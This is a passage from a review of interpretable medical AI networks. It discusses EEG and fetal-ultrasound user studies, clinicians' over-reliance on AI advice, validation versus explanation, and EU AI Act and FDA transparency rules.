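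The team had 50,697 samples from 2,711 patients at one hospital, labeled by 124 raters, and used about half of the samples for testing. The black-box baseline was SPaRCNet, the best earlier network for this task. ProtoPMed-EEG's AUC was 0.01 to 0.03 higher for five of the six classes and equal, after rounding, for the sixth. For seizures, it was 0.87, compared with 0.86 for SPaRCNet. Interpretability therefore did not reduce accuracy here, though ProtoPMed-EEG started from SPaRCNet's trained weights and so benefited from additional training. On 1,500 samples from another hospital, ProtoPMed-EEG's average AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.85.

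Eight people completed the user study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors. None was an expert in EEG. Each classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart, once with help and once without. The team randomly chose who got help first, which is better than a fixed order because practice then affects both conditions equally. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and all eight did better with help. They recognised 45% of seizures without help and 65% with it. Unlike the ophthalmologists, they took longer with help.

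The study does not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. The screen showed the new EEG together with a similar prototype and a bar chart of the network's class probabilities. A user could have improved greatly by choosing the class with the longest bar and ignoring the prototype. Users agreed with one another more often with help (62% against 47%), but this would happen whether they studied the prototypes or just copied the same predictions. A third condition with only the bar chart would have separated the two effects.

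The samples were also easier than many real ones, because the team chose recordings on which experts largely agreed. Across the full dataset, two raters agreed on average only 52% of the time. The study shows that non-experts can classify clear patterns much better with this system, but not that they would know when to overrule it on ambiguous ones.

Later work on interpretable EEG systems has mostly not measured whether they improve clinicians' decisions. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts prefer the explanations of its new prototype network to those of existing methods, but people can prefer an explanation that does not improve their decisions. *Between patterns and predictions* (Krumm, Terziev and colleagues, 2026) presents a map of EEG states on which a clinician can look up similar patients. It tests how well positions on the map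 predict recovery, but not whether the map improves clinicians' decisions.

### When explanations do not help

Nicolson and colleagues tested whether adding explanations to a prototype network's predictions helps clinicians more than the predictions alone. They adapted ProtoPNet to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician each estimated the age from 65 images, first without help, then with the network's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of training images that the network had matched to the new image.

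The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the network's estimate, and then to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation. The second drop was not significant (p = 0.6). The network's average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better by copying its estimates. They normally calculate fetal age from measurements and have no training in judging it by eye.

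The effect of the explanations varied widely between participants. Six of the ten became more accurate, two of them by 7.1 days, while four became less accurate, two of them by more than four days. One of these two had agreed with the network on 97% of images when shown only its estimates, but on 69% when also shown the explanations, and reported losing interest in the network's estimates. Another participant found it confusing that the boxes marked different parts of the skull from those in the test image. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. With only ten participants, some of these changes may be due to chance. Everyone also saw the explanations last, after doing the task twice.

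Nicolson and colleagues also measured reliance directly, with the weight of advice:

weight = (first estimate − revised estimate) / (first estimate − network's estimate).

If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, sees the network's estimate of 220 and changes the answer to 215, the weight is 15/20 = 0.75, because the answer moved 15 of the 20 days toward the network's estimate. The weight is 0 if the sonographer ignores the network and 1 if they adopt its estimate. The average weight was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, but the difference was not significant.

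The team counted reliance as appropriate if people moved towards the network's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and did not when it was further away. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, again with no significant difference. This measure can count a move as over-reliance even when it makes the estimate more accurate. If the true age is 209 days, the first estimate is 200 and the network's is 220, moving to 208 counts as over-reliance because the first estimate was closer than the network's, even though the move reduces the error from nine days to one.

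Studies of other explanation methods have equally mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Thirteen of them measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. The review defines explanations broadly, so these results are not specific to networks that are interpretable by design. A finding of no difference may also only mean that a study was too small to detect one. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

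Over-reliance explains some of the harm. In three of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In other studies, explanations of wrong advice lowered trust, as good explanations should. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review from 2026, links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians find very reassuring.

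Lower trust does not always prevent mistakes either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mainly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. It contrasts this with an experiment on 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice, but more when it was correct. Specialists may find it easier to recognise a bad recommendation, so a result from one group of clinicians may not hold for another.

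### Validation or explanation

These mixed results support Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), who argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to create justified trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when clinicians use them for individual patients. They recommend thorough validation as a more direct way to reach these goals. This means testing a network on new patients from the same source and then on patients from other hospitals.

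A hospital can use validation results to decide where a network would help, without a trace of any single prediction. SCORE-AI, for example, is a CNN that classifies routine EEGs. Its developers trained it on 30,493 recordings and tested it on three independent datasets. According to *Rewiring the brain*, a review of AI in epilepsy, it correctly recognised 90% of normal recordings in a multicentre test, compared with 73.3% for the consensus of three experts. It detected 86.7% of abnormal recordings, compared with the experts' 93.3%. One of the sonographers in Nicolson and colleagues' study wanted no explanation beyond proof that the algorithm was accurate.

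Supporters of interpretable networks can reply that this criticism applies mainly to post-hoc methods. Djoumessi and colleagues, for example, cite Ghassemi and colleagues as a reason to replace heatmaps computed afterwards with evidence that the network actually uses. The reply is sound about faithfulness, but it does not establish that the explanations are useful. The sonographers' network was also a prototype network, and its explanations brought no significant benefit.

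They can also reply that validation measures how often a network is wrong but does not identify the patients it is wrong about. A network with 90% accuracy may fail on a rare group that the test set hardly contains, and a trace might reveal that it relied on something irrelevant in one patient's scan, such as a chest tube. This helps when the clinician can recognise the irrelevant feature, but not with features such as JPEG compression, which ProtoPNet's explanations did not reveal.

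Medical software that does well in testing can still fail to help patients. Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, gives the example of older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Many US screening programmes adopted it in the 1990s and 2000s after promising tests, but it brought no clear clinical benefit and may have caused harm. Oakden-Rayner therefore regards randomised trials in real clinics as the best test, while accepting that they are slow and expensive. This criticism applies to any system, interpretable or not, that is tested without the people who will use it.

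Traces can also help developers find errors in the data, as Rudin argues, and developers have more time to investigate than a doctor with 12 seconds per image. Ghassemi and colleagues' argument is about decisions for individual patients, so it does not rule out this use.

None of these studies shows whether a hospital should accept lower accuracy in return for a trace. To find out, researchers would have to compare clinicians who use an interpretable network and its explanations with clinicians who see only the predictions of the best black box. The studies of ophthalmologists and sonographers used the same network with and without explanations, so they measured the benefit of the explanations but not whether it outweighs the extra errors of a less accurate network.

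### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act classes many AI systems in medical devices as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to "correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", taking into account the interpretation tools available, and must stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on such systems.

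These duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the date is now 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include both articles. Devices on the market before the deadline can stay there under the old rules unless their design changes significantly.

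Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main reasons for the decision, which is much less than a trace of the network's calculation. The right applies to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act, such as the triage of emergency patients, so it does not cover every diagnostic device.

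None of these articles requires interpretability by design. A manufacturer could add a post-hoc heatmap to an ordinary CNN and argue that the heatmap is one of the available interpretation tools. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026) reports that post-hoc methods already dominate in clinical AI. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) warned that a duty to explain black boxes amounts in practice to a duty to use post-hoc explanations, whose benefits they doubt.

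The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not make interpretability by design a general condition for medical devices either. In 2021, *Beware explanations from AI in health care* noted that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the agency had cleared or approved used black-box models. In non-binding transparency principles published in 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators asked manufacturers to communicate a device's purpose, development and performance and, when available, its logic. The words "when available" allow for networks whose logic nobody can state.

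US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. But the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images or signals such as EEG, so it gives the makers of the networks described here no incentive to make them interpretable.

Nicolson and colleagues see a gap in rules that assess an AI system as a product by itself. The European duty of oversight is based on the assumption that interpretation tools help people understand a system better, but some sonographers in the study made larger errors when they used such tools. The team proposes that regulators also consider tests of how explanations affect the decisions of different kinds of users.
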